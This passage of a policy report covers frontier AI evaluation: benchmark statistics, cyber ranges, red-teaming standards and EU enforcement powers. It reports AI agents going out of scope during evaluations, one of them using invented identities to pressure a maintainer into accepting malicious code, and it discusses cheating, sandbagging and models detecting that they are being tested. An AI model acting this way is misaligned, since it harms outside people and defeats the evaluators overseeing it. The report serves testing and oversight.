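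It is probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, UK AISI's other range at the time, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before. An evaluator would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% on a single range. At $85 a run, that would cost about $3,400 per version. For a government institute, the working time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the money.

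More runs would only measure success on that one network. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other networks needs more ranges, because two networks of similar size may differ greatly in difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has published statistical methods for this in its report NIST AI 800-3. The methods estimate how hard each item is and separate variation in difficulty from other sources of variation. NIST tried them on 22 models and three popular benchmarks and found that they often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But those benchmarks contain many short questions. An evaluator with only one or two ranges can't learn much about other networks, whatever statistical method they use.

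### The main tests for each systemic risk

Evaluators have very different kinds of test for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The table gives the main examples.

| Risk | Test and owner | Open or secret | Does it still separate the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), led by the Center for AI Safety | Open | Hardly |
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio and partners | Secret | Less well since models overtook the experts |
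| Cyber | The Last Ones and Zero Energy, UK AISI | UK AISI publishes descriptions and runs the tests itself | Partly |
| Loss of control | Time-horizon tasks, METR | Mostly secret | Poorly at the top |
| Manipulation | Experiments with people, by UK AISI and universities | Methods usually open | Yes, but studies are hard to compare |

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with weapons. These are easy to score, but a model can answer them with facts it could have read anywhere. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work, with 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025.

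Once models outscore human experts, small changes in their scores are hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for its "High" biological threshold and slightly better on the tests for the more severe "Critical" threshold. He worried about sandbagging, though chance could also explain a small drop.

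Cyber ranges are harder to build and don't necessarily last longer. According to Engadget, UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it every time. Mathur reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 out of 11 runs, excluding a twelfth that an infrastructure problem cut short (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

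The success rate doesn't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, but the time they took does. Help Net Security reports median runs of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can therefore keep learning from a range that models always solve if they record speed and cost. If they record only whether a model finished, they also get less warning that models are close to always solving the range. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the next models tested always did.

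UK AISI also found that a misconfigured router had let the models start further inside the network than intended. It plans to fix this in the next version, with separate tests that start inside and outside the network. Scores from the two versions won't be comparable unless UK AISI runs the same models on both.

Evaluators have no common definition of "hardened". UK AISI called Zero Energy a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These findings can both be true because Irregular used its own targets and standard of hardening.

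Irregular's tests also show why a single cyber score can mislead. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 of the company's medium and hard "Atomic" challenges at least once, 7 of 11 longer scenarios, and only 19 of 197 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite. Those Atomic challenges can no longer show improvement, while FrontierCyber left plenty of room for it. GPT-6 Astra then did much better on FrontierCyber but scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender would want to know both results, but an average would hide how little the evasion score changed.

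For loss of control, evaluators mostly test how much a model can do by itself. Here too, they are running out of long tasks that models can't already solve. UK AISI's cyber time horizons rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the 2.5 million token limit that UK AISI deliberately keeps low so that results stay comparable over time. METR describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

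METR has responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may keep showing differences between models for longer than coding problems do, but people have to grade them, and graders may disagree.

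Tests for manipulation have no equivalent of a cyber range. Researchers usually ask people for their views, let them talk to a model, then ask again and compare the change with that in a control group. In a large 2025 experiment, UK AISI researchers and university colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Such results are hard to reproduce exactly because they depend on the participants, the topic and current events. They also come from short conversations with consenting participants, which are very different from the manipulation that the Code describes.

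### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Benchmarks contain mistakes, which matter most when models get good. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, an open set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that models usually solved.

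A model that wrote only correct solutions could therefore lose up to 16 points. If two models score 80% and 84%, the difference may come from which of them happened to satisfy the faulty tests. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the new version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Readers can't measure progress by comparing this score with one from the old version, because the problems changed.

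A second kind of error, contamination, inflates scores. Benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce a memorised solution instead of working it out. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. Contamination can be unintentional, because developers train on huge collections of web pages and people discuss benchmarks online. In tests of dangerous capabilities, it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. It can also make a new model look like a big advance when it has only memorised more.

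Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps limit contamination but makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can inspect an open benchmark, rerun it and dispute its answers, whereas outsiders have to trust the owner of a secret one. FrontierMath, most of which is secret, had errors in a large share of its problems for more than a year. There is another reason to keep tests of weapons knowledge secret, which is that a good set of questions and answers might help someone build the weapon.

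Test questions can also stop being secret once they are used, because a developer that logs a remote test gets a copy of them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme to test models on data their developers have not seen in advance, starting with models that process images as well as text.

A sensible compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can then check the style and quality of the sample, and a model that scores much higher on the sample than on the secret questions has probably been trained on the sample. A few independent reviewers, bound by confidentiality, could check the secret questions for errors. The benchmark's owner would need to replace questions regularly and publish old ones once they are no longer useful, unless they are dangerous.

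### The novice trial and whether scores predict harm

Even a flawless benchmark may be a poor guide to what happens outside it. In biology, the best direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome was completing the core of that work, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

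These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. The trial showed no sign that AI helped novices complete the work, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains plausible.

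A score on a virology test can show that a model has relevant knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge a novice can use. Models of that generation already beat virologists on written problems, yet giving them to novices did not measurably help the novices finish the work. Novices may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and still have to do delicate work by hand.

The trial can't show that later models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025 with novices, and today's models are much more capable. They might give better instructions or help people correct their mistakes. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could make better use of the same advice. A developer who cites it to support a release in late 2026 can show at most that an older generation of models did not transform what beginners could do. New trials would help, but each takes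 months, and developers may release several models in that time.

A simulated cyberattack can be easier than a real one in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy was easier to attack because it had no human defenders and UK AISI had turned off some Windows protections, which did not work well with the simulation. But the network was also small and tidy, without real users or old systems, which made the attack harder because real companies often have neglected machines that an attacker can use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

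Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more generally that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which the tasks models managed in real work were much shorter than the usual projections imply, and in which the gap grew between June and October 2026. He suggests that benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work.

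This is a strong objection to forecasts about jobs or research, but a weaker one to estimates of danger. Employees may also give models harder assignments as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. More importantly, ordinary work requires reliability, but criminals who attack many companies can do without it. Some attacks are also easy to score, because the attacker either gets the administrator's password or does not.

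### Attempts at common standards

Official guidance on benchmarks is recent and voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft called NIST AI 800-2 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to consider their findings on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because an average score does not show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time.

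NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July. The document excludes the design of new evaluations, the interpretation of results, red-teaming and tests of agents, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Limiting the scope is a reasonable way to get governments to agree. But most of the tests that matter for cyberattacks and loss of control now involve agents, so evaluators have to find the guidance they need most in other sources.

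MLCommons, an industry consortium, has gone further towards a single shared test with its AILuminate benchmark, which grades chat models on their answers to thousands of hazardous prompts in 12 categories. The benchmark has a public set of prompts for practice and a secret set for official grading. The grades make products easier to compare, but they mainly show whether a product gives unsafe answers, not what the underlying model could do.

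Government institutes have also tested models together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete attack from it. The institutes published 95% intervals with the scores. A joint result is harder to dismiss as one government's opinion, and agreeing on a set-up can expose differences that the institutes would otherwise miss.

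The assessment appeared on 23 July 2026. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI may have used a different harness or budget, so its figure may not be comparable with those of the institutes. If it is, a benchmark used for official comparison had no room left to measure further improvement within six weeks of the assessment's publication.

### A single official benchmark

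Developers who choose their own tests can pick ones that make their models look good, and a regulator who receives a dozen different scores may not know how to use them. Requiring every developer to run one official benchmark under the same conditions would remove that choice and give the public a score it could compare across models.

However, if passing a benchmark were a condition for selling a product, developers would have strong reasons to train for it, and any errors in the benchmark would carry over into official decisions. The benchmark would also need replacing often, probably faster than a legal process allows. It would have to combine several risks into one result, although progress on one risk is little evidence of progress on another. Even within cyber, the gap between models depends on the test. For example, The Decoder reported that open-weight models were about four months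 behind the best closed models in overall cyber performance but about seven months behind on The Last Ones.

Two tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders, so one test alone can mislead readers about whether a newer model has improved. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But in UK AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its task several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

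Regulators would do better to standardise test conditions and reporting than to pick one test. They could require several tests for each risk, from more than one owner, with a common format for reporting the six conditions and the uncertainty. When an owner replaces a test, at least two older models should be tested on both versions, so that readers can tell whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder test.

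## What a red-teaming standard would fix

A developer can truthfully state that outsiders red-teamed its model whether two contractors spent an afternoon typing provocative requests into it or a team of specialists attacked the model's safeguards for three months. Readers need to know much more about the test to learn anything from the statement.

People also use "red-teaming" for different kinds of work. OpenAI uses it for stress-testing particular safeguards, and treats it as separate from sessions in which experts try their own scenarios on a model. UK AISI's *Blog* uses the "Red Team" label for attacks on safeguards, but also for the simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software unprompted, although nobody was attacking the model in that test.

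A red-teaming standard would require testers to settle the same few things before they start and to report them afterwards. Suppose a developer claims its safeguards stop criminals from using its chatbot to attack hospital networks, and hires a red team to check.

### Writing the protocol

The protocol begins by defining the harm and the attacker. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommends turning a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards have to meet. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state any assumptions about them, because safeguards that stop a bored teenager may only slow down a ransomware gang.

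Which adversaries testers consider depends partly on who can access the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of a model with limited distribution concentrate on sophisticated attackers who might put in a lot of effort. For a widely available model, testers also have to consider what unskilled people could do if they kept trying.

The red team's skill, time and budget should be close to the adversary's, but this is hard to arrange. Four testers working for two weeks put in about 320 hours. Ten professionals working for three months, roughly the non-state threat in the Code of Practice's security rules, would put in about 4,800. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time and expertise, and that a realistic imitation may be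 too dangerous or unethical. A protocol can at least state the hours for both the red team and the assumed adversary, so that readers can see how large the gap is.

The protocol also has to specify the model version and its safeguards. UK AISI distinguishes between safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system and those that keep dangerous people from using it at all. If the developer gives the red team ready-made accounts, the test skips the second kind. If the developer also agrees not to ban those accounts, the testers can keep going long after a real attacker would have lost access. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader could not guess how they affect the result.

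A success criterion defines what counts as breaking the safeguards. This could be any answer that violates the developer's rules, a correct answer to one dangerous question, or a general method that gets answers to almost any dangerous question. A general method is far more serious because thousands of people can copy it once one person finds it. Without a definition, a red team that reports "12 successes" could have found 12 rude replies or 12 general methods. The criterion should also take account of what attackers could do without the model. NIST's draft covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds. An answer that repeats the first page of a web search might break the developer's rules but would add very little risk.

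A stopping rule determines when testing ends. Suppose safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, and the team plans to stop after 100 attempts in a row without a success. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it will stop after the first 100 attempts, having found nothing. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a good way to save money on repeated runs. But in red-teaming, a stable estimate may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas. It is safer to fix the number of hours in advance and extend the testing if the team is still finding new kinds of failure near the end.

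When a red team finds a weakness, the developer usually repairs it, and the earlier results then describe an outdated version. The original attack will probably fail on the repaired version because the developer designed the repair to stop it. A useful retest also tries variations and includes some testing by people who have not seen the original attack. The evaluators in the METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI had not verified the company's patches. Attackers also keep developing new methods after release, so UK AISI recommends regular reassessment.

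The final report should give the hours worked, the number of attempts and every success, including those the developer has since fixed. If it gives only the result after repairs, readers can't tell whether the team needed ten minutes or ten weeks to break through. The time taken may be the best available guide to how soon someone will find the next weakness. The details of working attacks should stay confidential. UK AISI suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant outsiders for critique and publish a version, redacted if necessary.

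### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula used earlier for failed attempts at a task. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large, an approximation called the rule of three. For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%.

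A success rate of 1% would still allow about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, and a popular product could easily attract that many attempts. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports testing on a much larger scale, in which 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one in every 29 attempts.

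But extra attempts help only if they resemble what attackers will do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that test results support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, and that it is much less clear how far they apply in other contexts. Attackers do not draw their attempts from the red team's set, because they see what fails, change their approach and tell each other what works. If the safeguards stop every kind of request the red team thought of but miss one it did not, the red team would measure a success rate of 0% even after 30,000 attempts. An attacker who found the gap might succeed nearly every time.

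The attempts within a test are often not independent either. If 300 attempts are rewordings of ten ideas, the team may learn little more from them than from ten attempts, for which the upper bound is 26%.

Counting whole campaigns makes more sense when the adversary is adaptive. Suppose five separate teams, each as skilled as the assumed adversary, spend 200 hours each trying to break the safeguards, and all fail. The 95% upper bound on a similar team's chance of success in 200 hours is then 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 campaigns without a single success, which no developer is likely to pay for.

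A developer therefore can't rely on statistics alone to show that its safeguards will hold against determined attackers. It also needs arguments about how the safeguards work, how soon it would notice misuse and how fast it could respond. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

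The rule of three can also be too pessimistic. Good red-teamers try the most likely weak points first, so 300 failed attempts by experts are stronger evidence than 300 by people trying things at random. Nobody can reliably say how much stronger, so a report should describe the testers' experience instead of presenting the 1% as a measured limit on the success rate of real attacks.

### What the existing documents leave open

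The main international standard for red-teaming AI is unfinished. ISO and IEC, two global bodies that jointly set computing standards, registered the project in April 2025 as TS 42119-7. It will give guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting red-teaming for all types of AI system. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as a project at the end of August 2026.

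Singapore has proposed a related standard, 42119-8, on testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that delegates from more than 35 national bodies would discuss it in April. In June, ISO/IEC listed it as an approved work item and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. It covers systems that take text and return text, so agents that act through software tools seem to fall outside it, although they caused the most serious testing incidents of 2026.

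| Document | Status | What it settles | What it leaves to developers or testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025, voluntary | Developers test safeguards under adversarial pressure, in more depth the more they rely on them | Success criterion, number of attempts and stopping rule |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second public draft of January 2025, voluntary | Seven objectives, from identifying misuse risk to disclosing how the developer manages it | Which of the suggested practices to follow |
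| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In development | Terms, planning and reporting for red-teaming | Probably any figures specific to frontier models |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In development | Methods for testing text systems and interpreting the results | Tests of agents |
| UK AISI's principles | Published in February 2025, voluntary | Five steps, from stating requirements to justifying the conclusion | The requirements themselves and how much evidence is enough |
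| Frontier Model Forum's report | Description of industry practice | What adversarial testers need, such as a list of known vulnerabilities | Whether to test this way at all |

The Code is the only one of these documents tied directly to legal duties. It requires developers to consider whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. These are the right things to examine, but a developer could claim to have examined them after 100 attempts or 100,000. A recital in the Code also lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. The ISO/IEC work could therefore fill some of the gaps or, if it turns out weak, give developers an easier text to follow.

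NIST's draft is more candid about the difficulties, describing safeguards as often "brittle" and methods for evaluating them as "nascent". But it was partly based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in the month the draft appeared. In comments on the draft, CDT (2025), a US digital rights group, asked for more emphasis on independent experts from diverse disciplines and for documentation that is useful to its intended audience.

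UK AISI's principles are probably the most practical starting point, because they include a template of concrete questions and have the developer commit to a requirement before collecting evidence. Their weakness is that the developer writes the requirement. A developer that assumes only amateurs will attack can follow all five steps and learn nothing about professional attackers. The institute still considers technical practice unsettled. On 12 October 2026, it set out which practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it would help develop them.

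### Containing the test

Red-teamers and evaluators also have to protect people outside the test. On 30 July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, this happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, in the cyber tests with open internet access described earlier. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, UK AISI called this its clearest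 example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of its usual rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs. Even if those runs were independent and all five models had the same rate, that rate could still be as high as about 7% by the rule of three.

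The design of the test contributed to the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions, so better instructions alone would not have been enough.

UK AISI took much longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and no system monitored the evaluation itself. After general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, staff ended all the runs within an hour.

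Since the incident, UK AISI has required staff to justify internet access for a cyber range instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that the model can solve each task by the intended route. Designers should assume that a capable model may act out of scope, and limit in advance what it could do. UK AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and plans to have METR review the incident.

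A red-teaming standard could make most of these rules conditions for starting a test. It should also require a named person with the power to stop the test, and a plan for warning outsiders. UK AISI had to notify GitHub, where the agent had been active, and work with it to remove what the agent had left behind.

The protocol also needs a rule for scoring a model that takes unsanctioned actions. UK AISI has reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so this will come up often. If testers count an unsanctioned action only as a failed attempt, a low capability score could hide a dangerous propensity. They should report the action as a separate finding, whether or not the model completed its task.

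Information can also leak from a badly contained test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research activity, despite initial countermeasures. A model that can work this out has a strong clue that it is being tested.

### Fixed conditions and open methods

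The main argument for standardisation is that it would make results easier to compare. Tao (2026), in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, reports that common methods are meant to let organisations replicate and compare results. This is difficult at present because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, assessors design their studies inconsistently without technical standards. A standard could also set a minimum amount of testing, so that a developer could no longer describe a single afternoon of it as red-teaming. An evaluator who is offered four days with a model could cite the standard when asking for more time.

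A standard that listed the attacks to try would be much less useful. Developers would train their models to resist those attacks, as they can with a published benchmark, and passing would be almost no evidence that a model could resist an unlisted attack. Standards also take time to write, so a list fixed at the start of a project would miss newer attacks. TS 42119-7 was still in development 16 months after its registration, and in that time UK AISI published an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems.

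These are good reasons not to prescribe the methods, but a standard can still set the conditions. It can require a minimum number of hours, testers with relevant experience, a written success criterion, containment and a full report, while the red team chooses its own attacks. Developers would then find it much harder to train for the test, because they would not know which attacks to expect. The required hours would need regular review, since safeguards that took ten hours to break last year might take 500 now.

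Open methods make comparison harder, because two teams that each spend 500 hours may differ greatly in skill. One way to measure the difference would be to have each team also attack a model with known weaknesses. A team that found only 4 of 10 would have roughly a 60% chance of missing a weakness of similar difficulty in a new model, so its failure to find anything there should be given little weight.

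Two teams working separately could also compare their findings to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose Team A finds 12 weaknesses, Team B finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Team B found half of the weaknesses Team A found, so it may have found about half of all that exist, which would put the total near 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

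A short, fixed list of old attacks is still useful for checking that earlier repairs have held. Developers should pass it easily, and one that did not would have a problem to fix before the red team started work.

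## What the law requires and what regulators can demand

A developer can ignore a red-teaming standard unless someone has the power to enforce it. The law can require developers to bring in outside evaluators, though the developer still picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms. It can also let a regulator test the model, in which case the regulator decides what to examine and the developer must give access to its systems. The EU has adopted both approaches, although the duty to use outside evaluators rests largely on a voluntary code. Government evaluators in Britain and the United States work by agreement with developers.

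### The duty to bring in outsiders

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The article does not mention outside evaluators. A recital in the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", but recitals only explain the law and impose no duties. A developer can therefore argue that its own staff may do all the testing.

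Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, takes a stricter view. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she describes testing of very capable models by external experts as an obligation under the Act. That is nearly right for companies that signed the Code of Practice, because Appendix 3.5 commits them to it. But Meta refused to sign, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* notes. Meta can try to show that it complies with Article 55 another way, and if the Commission disagreed, they would have to argue about what "state of the art" means.

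Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference between the two models that could be expected to raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.

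The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders tested a month earlier. The exemption's weak point is the benchmark condition, because a benchmark that both models have mastered can't show that one is more dangerous. On UK AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, success rates alone would have made GPT-6.2 Astra look no more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A model that deliberately underperformed could also meet the condition.

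The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, the developer should start looking early, for example with an open call lasting 20 business days. If none comes forward, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Real shortages are likely, since only a few dozen organisations do this work and many launches may need them at once. But a developer could also create a shortage by offering only four days of access or demanding control over publication, then reporting that no qualified evaluator had accepted.

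In both cases, the developer has to justify the exemption in the model report it sends to the AI Office. The public may never see the justification, so it matters a lot how critically the Office reads it. The Office held a workshop on what should count as a qualified evaluator and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for an annual independent audit of frontier developers. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it is poorly timed for catching a dangerous model before release. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra within 2026, so several models could reach customers between audits.

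The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no fines for companies that break it. A company could plausibly keep its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by hiring an auditor who reads documents and never tests a model.

### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the European Commission gets access to models, appoints experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

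| Step | Provision | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Article 91 of the Act | Ask for the documents developers must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance |
| Structured dialogue | Articles 91 to 93 | Discuss the developer's tests and safeguards before taking a formal step |
| Access decision | Article 92; Article 2 of the Regulation | Specify what access the developer must give, and by when |
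| Evaluation | Article 92; Articles 3 and 4 of the Regulation | Test the model with its own staff or with experts it appoints |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Request compliance or mitigation, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Fines | Article 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some of the Commission's steps are optional, including the structured dialogue, so a developer can't insist on a dialogue before handing over access. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives the two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a developer is complying with the law when the information it has requested is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks at EU level. In either case, it first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.

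The AI Office can probably start an investigation on the second ground without waiting for a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, because the Act allows such investigations "in particular" after an alert. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, however, ties this ground to an alert.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would have to weigh such ties for METR and Apollo Research, which have worked inside the leading companies, but the Regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have them. The developer under test can submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence or qualifications but cannot veto the appointment.

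Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation of a model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An AI Office without the staff to evaluate models would therefore struggle to use this power too.

According to Mondaq, refusing access to a model carries the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rules. That maximum would be €600 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so the process is slow compared with a model launch.

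Under the Regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, so evidence that a model is dangerous may not be enough by itself.

### What an access decision can cover

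Under Article 2 of the Regulation, the Commission can ask for much more access than outside evaluators usually get. It can request interfaces, "internal access", source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and is not limited to that.

This is at least white-box access, the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The Regulation does not specify whether "system state" includes a model's activations. If it does, the Commission's testers could suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it then behaved worse.

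The Commission may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time). Higher throughput can make testing much faster. The hacking test described earlier would take more than 12 days at one million tokens a minute, but about 30 hours at ten million.

Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. This would probably let the Commission have filters switched off when it measures what a model can do. However, Article 2 does not mention helpful-only versions or fine-tuning, and a developer without a helpful-only version could object to making one. If the Commission had the weights and enough computing power, it could do the fine-tuning itself. The Regulation does not specify who pays for the computing.

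The Commission can make a developer turn off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, but the Commission would need its own logs to detect theft and to reconstruct what happened if a test went wrong. The experts it appoints must maintain information security protocols, but the Regulation sets no technical standard for how the Commission itself would store a model's weights, even though stealing them from the Commission would give a thief the same model as stealing them from the developer.

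Developers have some grounds for resisting a broad request. The access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and a developer could argue that the Commission can answer its question without the weights. The Commission would have a stronger case if it explained in its decision why an interface would not be enough, for example because black-box tests would be unlikely to find a suspected backdoor.

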